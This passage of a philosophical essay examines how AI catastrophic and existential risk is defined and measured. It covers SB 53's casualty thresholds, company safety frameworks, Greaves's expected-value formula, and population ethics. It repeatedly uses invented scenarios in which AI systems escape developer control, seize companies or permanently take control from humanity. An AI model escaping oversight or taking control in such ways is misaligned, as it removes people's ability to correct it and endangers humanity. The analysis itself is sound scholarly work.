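| C: permanent loss of control, in comfort | 1% | 0 | 0 | No |
| D: everyone dies | 1% | 8 billion | 80,000,000 | Yes |
| Total | 100% | | 80,030,000 | 4% |

The deployment has an expected death toll of about 80 million and a 4% chance of causing more than 50 deaths. Both figures are purely descriptive and come from the same data on deaths, but they can support opposite decisions.

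Suppose the developers can afford only one of two safeguards. The first would prevent the accident in B, so that A happens instead. This would reduce the chance of passing the threshold from 4% to 1%, but would reduce expected deaths by only 30,000, or about 0.04%. The second would cut the probability of D from 1% to 0.9%. This would reduce the chance of passing the threshold only from 4% to 3.9%, but would reduce expected deaths by 8 million. A regulator who cares only about the threshold would choose the first safeguard, and one who cares only about expected deaths would choose the second.

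A threshold treats all harms above it alike, so someone who thinks that extinction is far worse than an accident that kills a million people has a good reason not to use a 50-death threshold to set priorities. A measure of expected deaths does distinguish the two. But some people would deny that 8 billion deaths are exactly 8,000 times as bad as a million, and others would add that extinction destroys humanity's future.

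Neither measure counts C as a harm. A safeguard that turned every case of D into a case of C would prevent 80 million expected deaths, and counting that as an improvement seems right, since most people would rather live in comfort under machines than die. But a safeguard that prevented C entirely would achieve nothing by either measure, which is much harder to accept. Even Irene, who minded C far less than Paul did, would accept up to a 5% chance of extinction to avoid it.

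C might even score better than A. Everyone dies eventually, so the 8 billion deaths counted in D must be deaths that happen earlier than they otherwise would. If the machines that take control in C also cure most diseases, many people will die later than they would have in A. An analyst who subtracts postponed deaths from early ones would then give C a negative number of deaths and so count permanent loss of control as a benefit.

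SB 53 might still cover C under its second measure. It defines property as "tangible or intangible", so if AI systems escaped their developer's control and seized a few large companies in one incident, the losses could easily exceed $1 billion. But C would then count because of financial losses, which are mostly not what worries people who dread it. And if humans lost control gradually, by handing over one decision after another, there might be no single incident and no lost property, so C would fall outside the definition.

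### Choosing what to count and where to stop

SB 53's definition nearly passes Greaves's test, but a few of its words may be evaluative. "Murder" is a standard example of a thick concept, and "theft" and "extortion" seem to be thick too. In a statute, though, these words refer to crimes that other statutes define. A lawyer can work out whether conduct counts as theft in California without thinking that theft is wrong, just as an atheist can work out what counts as blasphemy. "Serious injury" and "meaningful human oversight" leave more room for judgment, and people who disagree about how much oversight is needed may disagree about whether a particular case qualifies.

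Most of the value judgments come earlier, when someone chooses the definition, including which harms to count. California's definition covers harm to people's bodies and property, whereas the EU's also covers harm to fundamental rights and society as a whole. An AI system that helped rig a national election without injuring anyone or damaging property could be a systemic risk in the EU but would not be a catastrophic risk in California.

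SB 53 also excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". If an AI system contributed to 60 deaths in a lawful military operation, those deaths would not count, even if 60 similar deaths in a criminal attack would. The exclusion may reflect the limits of a state's authority more than how bad the deaths are. Either way, the definition doesn't simply measure how much harm AI does.

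Analysts who count only deaths still have to decide what to divide them by. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* reports that American coal mining became safer between 1950 and 1970 as measured by accidental deaths per million tons of coal, but more dangerous as measured by deaths per thousand miners. A mining company might prefer the first measure and a miners' union the second. People who study AI face a similar choice between deaths per year, per user and per task.

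Counting harm also requires deciding which harm to attribute to the model. Google compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other companies have released. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

Suppose three companies each release a model that would help the same terrorist group kill 1,000 people, and any one of the models would be enough. Withdrawing one model would save nobody, so each company can truthfully report that its release adds no expected deaths. But compared with a world without the three models, the releases together cause 1,000 deaths. Anthropic writes that what matters from society's perspective is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", which favours the second comparison, although it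 uses this point to explain why it won't commit to some safeguards unless competitors adopt them too. Which comparison to use depends partly on what the number is for. A company deciding whether to release one more model needs to know what difference the release would make, while a government that can regulate all three companies needs the total.

The cut-off is another value judgment. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 casualties, according to an analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly, but the final law requires more than 50. No discovery about AI could have shown which number was correct. Legislators had to decide how much harm was enough to justify special duties for developers, and a lower number imposes those duties for the sake of smaller disasters. OpenAI says it set its much higher threshold so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate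 with their magnitude". That is a reasonable judgment about priorities, but someone who worries more about frequent smaller disasters could reasonably choose a lower threshold.

SB 53 seems to treat its thresholds for deaths and dollars as a different kind of choice from its technical terms. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" as the technology changes, but this requirement doesn't mention the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the thresholds.

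Anthropic's policy sets a cut-off for new chemical and biological weapons without using a number. It covers events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Governments have reported about 7 million deaths from the disease, around 140,000 times California's threshold, and estimates that include unreported deaths are much higher. The comparison also includes closed schools, lost jobs and months of isolation, which a death count omits. But anyone who applies it to a different kind of disaster has to judge which of these consequences matter and how much.

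### Whether $1 billion for 50 people is a price on life

Under SB 53, either more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses is enough to meet the threshold. Dividing the dollar figure by the number of casualties gives $20 million per person, but this does not show that California values a life at that amount.

SB 53 has two separate tests, one for casualties and one for property damage, joined by "or", with no exchange rate between them. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys property worth $900 million doesn't qualify, because it has too few casualties and too little property damage. If each death counted as $20 million in damage, the deaths would add $800 million, and the total of $1.7 billion would be far above the damage threshold.

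The division also ignores the difference between death and injury. Serious injuries to 51 people meet the threshold just as 51 deaths do, but that doesn't mean legislators think an injury is as bad as a death. Similarly, they may think that 51 deaths are much worse than losing $1 billion, and that both are bad enough for the law to apply.

The bill's history also suggests that its thresholds don't put a price on a life. When legislators lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50, they left the $1 billion threshold alone, so the supposed price of a life doubled from $10 million to $20 million. They are very unlikely to have changed their minds about the value of life. Dividing dollars by people in the same way gives about $100 million per person for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars are taken at their lowest values. For the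 surveys of experts described earlier, it gives anything from $100,000 to $2 billion, so if these were all prices, the highest would be 20,000 times the lowest.

Governments do use something closer to a price when they decide how much to spend on safety. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at about $13 million. Economists derive such figures from how people treat small risks to themselves. If 100,000 workers would each want an extra $130 a year to accept an additional 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would want $13 million for one expected death. Officials can then compare that sum with the cost of a safer road. The figure applies to small reductions in risk, and it doesn't mean someone may kill a person for $13 million. SB 53 doesn't weigh deaths against the cost of safety in this way. It specifies which dangers developers must assess and report,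 and a developer can't avoid those duties by offering to pay $20 million per victim.

Still, by putting both harms in one definition, legislators made a value judgment that purely financial losses can be serious enough to count as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks no loss of property could be catastrophic as long as everyone is safe can understand the definition perfectly and still object to calling such a loss a catastrophe.

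### In defence of counting

Choosing a count takes many value judgments, but outsiders can check a number more easily than a term like "severe harm", which Google uses. After an accident, a coroner can establish how many people died, and an accountant can estimate the losses, whatever either of them thinks about AI. Nobody outside Google can check in the same way whether harm was "severe" or only "significant". Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and a company that applies its own undefined terms has an incentive to apply them leniently.

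Counting is less useful before any harm has happened, which is when most of these rules apply, and it would be impossible after human extinction. Before an attack, a developer has to judge whether more than 50 deaths are "foreseeable", and two honest developers may disagree.

Companies therefore mostly test what their models can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That test doesn't measure deaths or dollars. The claim that this capability could lead to thousands of casualties is a prediction, and it could be wrong even if the test result is right.

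Numbers can also help people with different values agree. One legislator may support a threshold of 50 deaths because she wants to minimise suffering, another because he believes companies have no right to endanger strangers, and a third because insurers in his district asked for a clear rule. None of them has to persuade the others about ethics. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these incompletely theorised agreements, and argues that they allow societies to make laws despite deep moral disagreement.

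This kind of agreement works well when cases resemble the ones the legislators had in mind. All three would call a pandemic that kills thousands of people a catastrophe, but they would disagree about outcome C. The first might not object to it if people really are comfortable, the second might think it violates everyone's rights, and the third might ask whether the insurance policies are still valid. The threshold they agreed on can't settle this disagreement because it is a number of deaths, and nobody dies in C.

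## Badness measured by the value of the future that is lost

Outcome C kills nobody, so we can't distinguish it from A by counting deaths. People who dread C are mostly thinking about what humanity could never again do or decide. Researchers who study the worst risks try to capture this loss by measuring how much of the future's value an event removes. They call an event that removes most of it an existential catastrophe.

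In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is endurable if its victims could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would kill them or leave them permanently unable to live the sort of life they aspire to. Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is global and terminal, which means it could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

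*Endgame Philosophy* objects that this standard is too strict because it leaves out mass suffering that humanity survives. But Bostrom didn't think endurable risks were acceptable. He said a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would be extremely horrible, though he classed it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

### Why extinction is both too wide and too narrow

A definition that mentioned only human extinction would be much simpler, but Greaves explains why it would include events that are not catastrophes. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, because the universe will one day be unable to support life. Our descendants might also evolve into a new species, which would make *Homo sapiens* extinct without anyone dying early. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, calls this the Problem of Good Extinction and imagines successors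 who are wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are.

Greaves repairs the definition in several steps and arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Each change depends on a judgment about what matters:

| Change | Case it deals with | Judgment behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Add "premature" | Humanity lasts as long as physics allows | Only an early end is a loss worth worrying about |
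| Replace "human species" with "intelligent, sentient life" | Another species with similar minds replaces humans | Minds matter, and membership of a species doesn't |
| Leave out "on Earth" | Humans abandon Earth and flourish elsewhere | Location has no importance in itself |
| Add "Earth-originating" | Humans die out while unrelated aliens flourish | The size of the loss matters, not its share of all the value in the universe |

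The new words may all be descriptive, since whether a creature can feel is a question of fact. But someone who thinks human beings matter because they are human, and not only because they are intelligent and can feel, would reject the second change.

That change is especially important for AI, because AI systems also originate on Earth. Torres describes a future in which a religious extremist's mind runs on a computer. It copies itself, and the copies make themselves superintelligent, kill every human, settle the galaxy and live happily. In this future, Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and, at least by the standards of people who want humanity to develop into something greater, fulfilled its potential. Bostrom's definition therefore seems to imply that no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction.

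Greaves accepts something close to this. She thinks that if AI systems that feel nothing replaced humanity but then created large numbers of other beings with good lives, this need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view. So even outcome D, in which everyone dies, might not count as an existential catastrophe if the AI system survives. Whether it counts could depend partly on a factual question about what the system can feel or create, and partly on whether an impartial point of view is the right one.

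Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims as our current population or any future population that we care about. This handles both problems, as long as we would welcome the wiser successors and don't want the extremist's copies to kill us. The definition may even be purely descriptive, because what people care about is a fact about them. But people care about different populations, so an outcome that is an existential catastrophe for one group could be a success for another.

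Even the repaired extinction definition leaves out events that seem about as bad as extinction. Greaves mentions a nuclear war that reduces the survivors to subsistence for good, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people Earth can support. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine an inescapable totalitarian regime that takes over the world. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime's takeover did most of the damage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend saying "extinction risk" when people mean extinction, since everyone understands the term.

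### What humanity's "potential" is

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised his definition. An existential risk now threatens premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. He divided these risks into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible:

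- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches it in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put this right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

Bostrom says that the criteria for the first two classes are purely descriptive and those for the other two are normative, so the concept is partly evaluative. He compares it to the concept of democracy. A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but classifying some real governments requires a value judgment.

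Outcome C is a difficult case. Nobody has died, and if the machines in charge keep improving technology, C isn't stagnation either. It can then count only as a flawed realisation, and whether it does depends on how much of the possible value we judge a comfortable life without control to contain.

Bostrom also changed how he related existential catastrophe to badness. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted all premature extinctions as existential catastrophes, including any that turn out to be relatively benign. He denied that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, and said one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. So someone who shows that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the 2013 sense still needs a further premise to conclude that this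 would be bad. Bostrom thinks this premise is usually reasonable.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", where "humanity" includes any new moral agents we give rise to. Joe Carlsmith later used this definition in his argument about AI. Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia that lasts forever and has little or no value.

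Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord as saying that he deliberately leaves both the meaning of "potential" and the thresholds imprecise, but that the greater part of our potential must be gone. If humanity could do far better than it does now, permanently locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe, even if it didn't look like a disaster. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate a child, who doesn't suffer immediately but may lose most of what life could have offered.

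Greaves considers three ways to make "potential" precise. One is the value of the best future that is still possible. A problem with this definition is that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in theory restore humanity atom by atom.

A more realistic problem is a worldwide dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing. Suppose that before the takeover the expected value of the future is 100, that this is also the value of the best possible future, and that a successful revolt would restore it. A lasting dictatorship is worth 5 and extinction 0. These numbers are invented. After the takeover, the best possible future is still worth 100, so humanity has lost none of its potential in this sense. But its expected value has fallen to

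0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95

The second option defines potential as expected value, which would make the takeover a huge loss. The third defines it as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action. Greaves rejects the third definition because many of the worst futures, including lasting dictatorships, are bad because we don't expect humanity to act in the best way. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is expected value, and that using the term "expected value" would be less confusing.

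### Greaves's formula

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed a definition based on losing "a large fraction of expected value". Greaves makes this more exact. An event is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(event) > α × (E − E(extinction))

E is the expected value of the world's future as things stand. E(event) is what it would be if the event happened, and E(extinction) is what it would be if humanity immediately and painlessly died out. The threshold α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, because the concept is vague.

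The dictatorship reduces expected value by 100 − 5.95 = 94.05, while extinction would reduce it by 100. The dictatorship has therefore destroyed about 94% of the value of humanity's future, which makes it an existential catastrophe at both the 50% and 90% thresholds. If the chance of a successful revolt were 6% instead of 1%, the loss would be 89.3%, and the dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe only at the 50% threshold.

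The formula compares differences in value, so it doesn't need a natural zero, which utilities lack. If we add 50 to every number in the example, the dictatorship still destroys about 94% as much value as extinction would.

Extinction works as the benchmark only if it would be very bad, which Greaves assumes for simplicity. Some views about future people imply that it wouldn't be. If extinction were exactly as good as the future we expect, the right-hand side of the formula would be zero, and any loss, however small, would be an existential catastrophe. If extinction were an improvement, the right-hand side would be negative, and even an event that made no difference would count. Greaves says people who hold such views would need another benchmark.

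Applying the formula to the invented deployment shows how values affect a probability of existential catastrophe. Suppose Irene's and Paul's utilities measure how good they think each outcome is. Deploying the AI system has an expected value of 0.9892 for Irene and 0.9802 for Paul, and D, in which everyone dies, is worth 0 to both of them. C is worth 0.95 to Irene, so for her it would destroy about 4% of the future's value. It is worth 0.05 to Paul, so for him it would destroy about 95%. Although they agree about the probability of every outcome, Irene therefore counts only D as an existential catastrophe and puts the risk at 1%, while Paul also counts C and puts it at 2%.

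B, the accident that kills a million people, isn't an existential catastrophe for either of them. It even raises expected value slightly, to 0.99, because if B happens, C and D don't.

### How an event's probability affects whether it counts

The formula can also lead people with the same values to disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that some forecasters are already 99% sure that a lasting dictatorship is coming. For them, the expected value of the future is already 5.95, and the dictatorship's arrival lowers it to 5. That is a loss of only 16%, so the arrival isn't an existential catastrophe relative to their evidence. It would be one for forecasters who had expected a future worth 100. Greaves recognises that when something bad is already almost certain, it is close to being the status quo. But this makes it awkward to add up the probabilities of existential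 catastrophes, since sufficiently pessimistic forecasters would have to leave out some of the events they fear most.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord write that if people living under a dictatorship later lose their small chance of escape, this is a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the remaining expected value. With the numbers above, it destroys only 16%. Their claim holds only if life under the dictatorship is worth less than even a tiny chance of freedom. If a lasting dictatorship were worth 0.05 instead of 5, losing the chance of escape would reduce expected value from about 1.05 to 0.05, or by 95%.

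Good events can also raise expected value. If the revolt succeeds, it jumps from 5.95 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They think the origin of life may have been one.

A future can also be disappointing without an existential catastrophe in this sense. If the best possible future is worth 100 but humanity could never expect more than 10, a future worth 10 involves no loss of expected value. Bostrom's definition could still count it as a flawed realisation, because it contains only a small part of the value that was possible. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that preventing futures with almost no value is not enough, since humanity could survive and still fall far short of what it could achieve.

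### Causing a catastrophe and discovering one

Greaves defines existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, rather than by the value an event actually destroys. If actual value were the measure, helping a stranger across the road could be an existential catastrophe. It can affect who meets whom, and so which people are born, and a descendant of one of those people might become a permanent dictator a century later. Greaves finds this implication "arguably a little strange", though not necessarily wrong. Using expected value avoids it, because nobody could have predicted the connection.

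But expected value can fall either because an event makes the future worse or because it reveals that the future was already worse than people thought. Greaves illustrates the second case with a secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and people reasonably hope to overthrow it. Only the inner circle knows that the dictatorship's AI technology makes this impossible. When everyone else finds out, expected value falls, even though the lock-in had already happened.

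Suppose that, before the discovery, the evidence suggests a 10% chance that the dictatorship is permanent. The expected value of the future is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5. The discovery shows that the dictatorship is permanent, so the expected value falls to 5, a loss of more than 94%. If we calculate E(event) in the ordinary way, by updating on the fact that the event has happened, the discovery is an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it is only evidence of one, much as a scan can reveal cancer without causing it.

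Her solution is to ask what would happen if the event occurred while everything it doesn't cause stayed the same, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging. Finding evidence of a lock-in doesn't cause one, so the probability of a lock-in stays at 10% and the expected value stays at 90.5. This means imagining that the evidence would be misleading in most cases, which sounds odd, but it separates the effects of the discovery from what people would learn from it.

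Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe still depends on how much of it the description includes. For someone who thinks that any such dictatorship has only a 10% chance of being permanent, "a dictatorship takes over" reduces expected value from 100 to 90.5, which is far too small a drop to count. "A dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow takes over" can describe the same takeover, but it reduces expected value to 5, which does count.

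Greaves also considers using objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord did. The chance of a successful revolt could be close to zero even if nobody knew it, so the catastrophe would be the takeover rather than the discovery. Fundamental physics might make everything that happens certain in advance, so these chances would have to come from some higher-level theory, like the one John F. Kennedy presumably had in mind when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities because it is unclear whether the right theory would belong to psychology, social science or something else.

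### Replacing the evaluative words

Greaves knows of no purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe except those based on premature extinction. She points out that people discuss these events because they would be so bad, but the definition doesn't have to say so. Even so, she doubts Cotton-Barratt and Ord's suggestion that a descriptive definition would be better for science or for people with different values. She would rather have scientists study particular events under descriptive names.

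Irene and Paul show why a descriptive definition might not help people who disagree about values. If they define an existential catastrophe as the loss of most of the future's expected value, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about whether C is one. If they define it as "human extinction or the permanent loss of human control", they agree that C is one but disagree about whether all existential catastrophes are terrible. Neither disagreement seems easier to discuss.

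Greaves sees a better reason to add some descriptive content. Someone can start with an evaluative definition, work out which realistic events it covers, and replace some of the evaluative language with a description of those events. The new definition is usually narrower, but it focuses attention on the cases that seem most important. Paul might move from "loss of most of the future's value" to "extinction or permanent loss of human control" this way and see little difference between them. Irene would say he had added something that isn't nearly bad enough.

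The replacement depends on beliefs about facts as well as values. In one of Greaves's examples, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all their lives. They have no descendants, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. With enough victims, this destroys as much expected value as extinction would, but Greaves's preferred definition excludes the case because the loss isn't permanent. She considers the case unrealistic and wants to concentrate on dangers that could arise. But if someone could one day run enormous numbers of digital minds that suffer, a similar case might be realistic, and requiring permanence would exclude one of the worst things that could happen.

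### Whether these definitions assume a particular vision of the future

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the study of existential risk depends on a controversial set of values, which it calls the Techno-Utopian Approach. This approach combines transhumanism (the view that it would be valuable for us to develop into beings with far greater capacities), the utilitarian aim of creating as much well-being as possible, and the view that the far future should often determine what we do now. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by two of its researchers, Beard and Torres, likewise describes the field's first wave as explicitly transhumanist.

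Cremer and Kemp's best example is a world in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years without much new technology. Under Bostrom's definition, this is permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war next year. Many people would find it absurd to put the two in the same category.

Bostrom defines stagnation in purely descriptive terms, as humanity never reaching a certain level of productivity and control over nature. But counting stagnation as an existential catastrophe is the most controversial value judgment in his classification, and a critic who looked only for evaluative words would miss it. Bostrom argues that mature technology could produce enormous numbers of long and fulfilling lives, so losing the opportunity to develop it would probably be a great loss. Someone who doesn't think it matters whether those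 extra people ever exist has little reason to agree.

The definitions based on expected value are less vulnerable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" means whatever we care about, and Greaves's formula doesn't require value to be well-being. A person who values equality and harmony with nature above all else could give the billion sustainable years a value of 100.

Cremer and Kemp answer that this neutrality is only theoretical. In *The precipice*, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they complain that he doesn't explain why humanity needs farming to fulfil its potential. They also think that an abstract definition can hide its author's values, whereas Bostrom states his openly, which makes them easier to identify and reject. Torres had made a related objection to "potential". A transhumanist may think that humanity fulfils its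 potential by becoming posthuman, an anarcho-primitivist by returning to hunting and gathering, and Torres says that no facts could settle the matter. The example doesn't establish that last claim, because disagreement about what potential is doesn't by itself show that nobody is right.

Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and then spend a long time reflecting together on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't identify threats to their potential until they know what it is. They concede that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could eliminate many plausibly good futures at once. Bostrom similarly argues that if we are deeply unsure about what is valuable, we have reason to preserve our ability to find out and to act on what we learn.

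This reply works well for extinction, which removes every option humans have. It works less well when protecting one option means giving up another. Suppose governments permanently banned advanced AI to prevent both C and D. Ord gives an irrevocable decision to abandon further technological progress as an example of an existential catastrophe. If humanity needed advanced AI to reach technological maturity, Bostrom would have to call the ban permanent stagnation. Someone content with today's level of technology would consider the ban a successful safety measure. A temporary ban would avoid this conflict, because people could change their minds later.

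Bostrom also argues that people don't have to be utilitarians to want to prevent existential catastrophes. They may feel loyalty to the shared projects of humanity, as the philosopher Robert Adams does, or a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views give us reasons to prevent extinction, but deny that most of them support the same priorities about the far future. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are utilitarians. They acknowledge that an unpopular view isn't necessarily false, but think it is dangerous for a field with political influence to rely on one.

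They recommend studying separately how likely extinction and other global catastrophes are, how bad extinction would be, and which kinds of society are good or bad. This would prevent some simple mistakes. For example, they report that journalists have repeatedly presented Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although his figure also covers permanent collapse and dystopia.

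The recommendation is close to Greaves's advice to study particular events under descriptive names, though she keeps the evaluative definition that Cremer and Kemp criticise. An analyst who followed either could report a 1% probability that everyone dies and a 1% probability that humans permanently lose control but live in comfort. To add the two and call the result a 2% existential risk, the analyst would also have to judge that the second outcome is nearly as bad as the first.

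## How the badness of extinction depends on one's view of future people

Greaves's benchmark for catastrophes assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Outcome D, in which everyone dies, would be terrible for the 8 billion people it kills. But Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and early. The difference is that others will outlive them. Philosophers could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how much that difference matters.

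To see the effect of ethics alone, suppose that D has a 1% probability and that a trillion more people will live if humanity avoids it.

### What different views imply about outcome D

The total view holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, summed over everyone who ever lives. If future lives are good on average, D is bad both because it kills 8 billion people and because it prevents a trillion good lives. Counting each life as one unit, the expected loss is

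0.01 × (8 billion + 1 trillion) = 10.08 billion lives

If only the living count, the expected loss is 80 million lives, so including future people makes D 126 times as bad. Measuring the loss in years of life makes the difference larger, because people alive today have already lived part of their lives. If each living person would lose 40 years and each future person would have lived for 73, including future people makes D about 229 times as bad.

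The total view leaves open whether future lives will be good. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Derek Parfit leaned towards thinking that the future will be worth having, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good.

A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for the underlying idea: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If D happens, the trillion future people never exist, so D isn't worse for any of them, and the expected loss on this view is only 80 million lives.

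The two views differ most about extinction in which nobody is killed. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children. On a person-affecting view, this is bad only if it makes life worse for people already alive, for instance because nobody is left to care for the last generation. On the total view, it could be nearly as bad as D.

A simple person-affecting view can't easily explain why it is bad to create miserable lives. Most people think a couple have a strong reason not to have a child if they know that any child they had would live in constant agony, even though the child wouldn't exist otherwise. Many philosophers therefore accept an asymmetry in which it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones.

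Taken strictly, the asymmetry can make extinction look good. If 1% of the trillion future lives would be miserable, D would prevent 10 billion miserable lives and kill only 8 billion people. The loss of the other 990 billion lives would not count against it. Mogensen has argued that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children. One way to avoid that conclusion is to say that happy lives can make up for miserable ones in the same future but are not a reason to create a future.

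A further difficulty, raised by Teruji Thomas, is that the asymmetry alone doesn't determine what to do under uncertainty. The developers can at most lower the probability of D, perhaps from 1% to 0.9%, and doing so would make people alive today somewhat worse off. Someone who holds the total view can compare such options by multiplying value by probability, but the asymmetry has to be combined with an additional theory.

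Suffering-focused views give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness. Suppose an average future life contains 70 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. If both count equally, the life is worth 50. If suffering counts five times as much, the life is worth 70 − 100 = −30, and preventing a trillion such lives is a benefit. The life's value becomes negative once suffering counts more than 3.5 times as much as happiness.

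Someone who holds such a view doesn't have to approve of killing everyone. They can accept the evaluative claim that extinction would be better and still believe that killing is wrong whatever the consequences. People with suffering-focused views may also be very worried about AI, because a future in which someone uses it to cause vast suffering would be much worse than D.

Concern for animals can lead to the same conclusion without any special weight on suffering. Greaves notes that some people think early extinction would be an improvement even on the total view, because of what humans do to other species. Todd May, for example, argued in 2018 that people should take this idea seriously, since humans torment so many animals and will probably continue to. People slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals a year, or about ten per living person, which is 730 over a 73-year life. If each of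 those animals' lives contains, on average, more than 1/730 as much net suffering as a human life contains net well-being, the animals' suffering outweighs the human's well-being.

This argument depends heavily on empirical facts, including how humans die out. It would fail if people stopped factory farming, and it leaves out wild animals, which human extinction could help or harm. Mogensen observes that an engineered pandemic would probably spare distantly related species, but an AI system that killed every human might kill the animals too.

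Every view of future people faces serious objections. The total view implies that for any world of billions of very happy people, a world with enough lives barely worth living would be better, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves (2017) explains in *Population axiology* that mathematicians and philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy every condition people find compelling in this area, so choosing a theory means deciding which intuition to give up.

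### Reasons that don't depend on adding up well-being

Extinction might also be bad for reasons other than lost well-being, and Greaves cites arguments for this by Samuel Scheffler and Stefan Riedener. Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that everyone else will die thirty days after they do. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they now value, such as looking for a cure for cancer, because its point depends on people who come later. Riedener suggests that, on Thomas Aquinas's Christian ethics, humans would completely fail to fulfil their God-given nature if they drove themselves extinct.

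*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines the danger of disasters caused by particle colliders. It gives a reason close to Scheffler's for counting future lives: our lives have value largely because they are part of a continuing human history. It acknowledges that counting them is controversial.

Other philosophers, including G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, believe that people should conserve valuable things that already exist, and that humanity is one of them. Mogensen points out that this affects what counts as survival. If the aim is to conserve humanity as it is, replacing it with radically different descendants could be a loss, however happy they are.

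Someone with a person-affecting view of well-being can accept all these reasons. But the reasons don't get stronger as the number of future people grows, since D ends human history once, whether another trillion people would have lived or only a few billion. To include this loss in expected badness, an analyst has to decide how many deaths it is equivalent to. If it is equivalent to another 8 billion, the expected loss from D doubles to 160 million, still far below the total view's 10 billion.

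### How many future lives are at stake

People who accept the total view can also disagree enormously about how bad D is, because they disagree about how many people would otherwise live. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that researchers have greatly exaggerated the number. Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and criticises only the calculations. The table applies several estimates from the paper to D:

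| Assumption about the future | Future lives | Expected loss from D | Compared with counting only the living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth rates stay low | 30 billion | 380 million | About 5 times |
| 10 billion lives per century, 20% risk of extinction per century | 40 billion | 480 million | 6 times |
| 10 billion lives per century, 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 10.08 billion | 126 times |
| 10 billion lives per century for 500 million years, no risk | 50 quadrillion | 500 trillion | About 6 million times |

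The last row uses an illustration by William MacAskill, which assumes that humanity lasts as long as the Earth remains habitable. Thorstad objects that this ignores background risk, the other dangers that could end humanity later. Even if the developers prevent D, a pandemic might kill everyone in the next century. With a background risk of 1% per century, humanity can expect to survive about 99 more centuries, which gives roughly a trillion lives.

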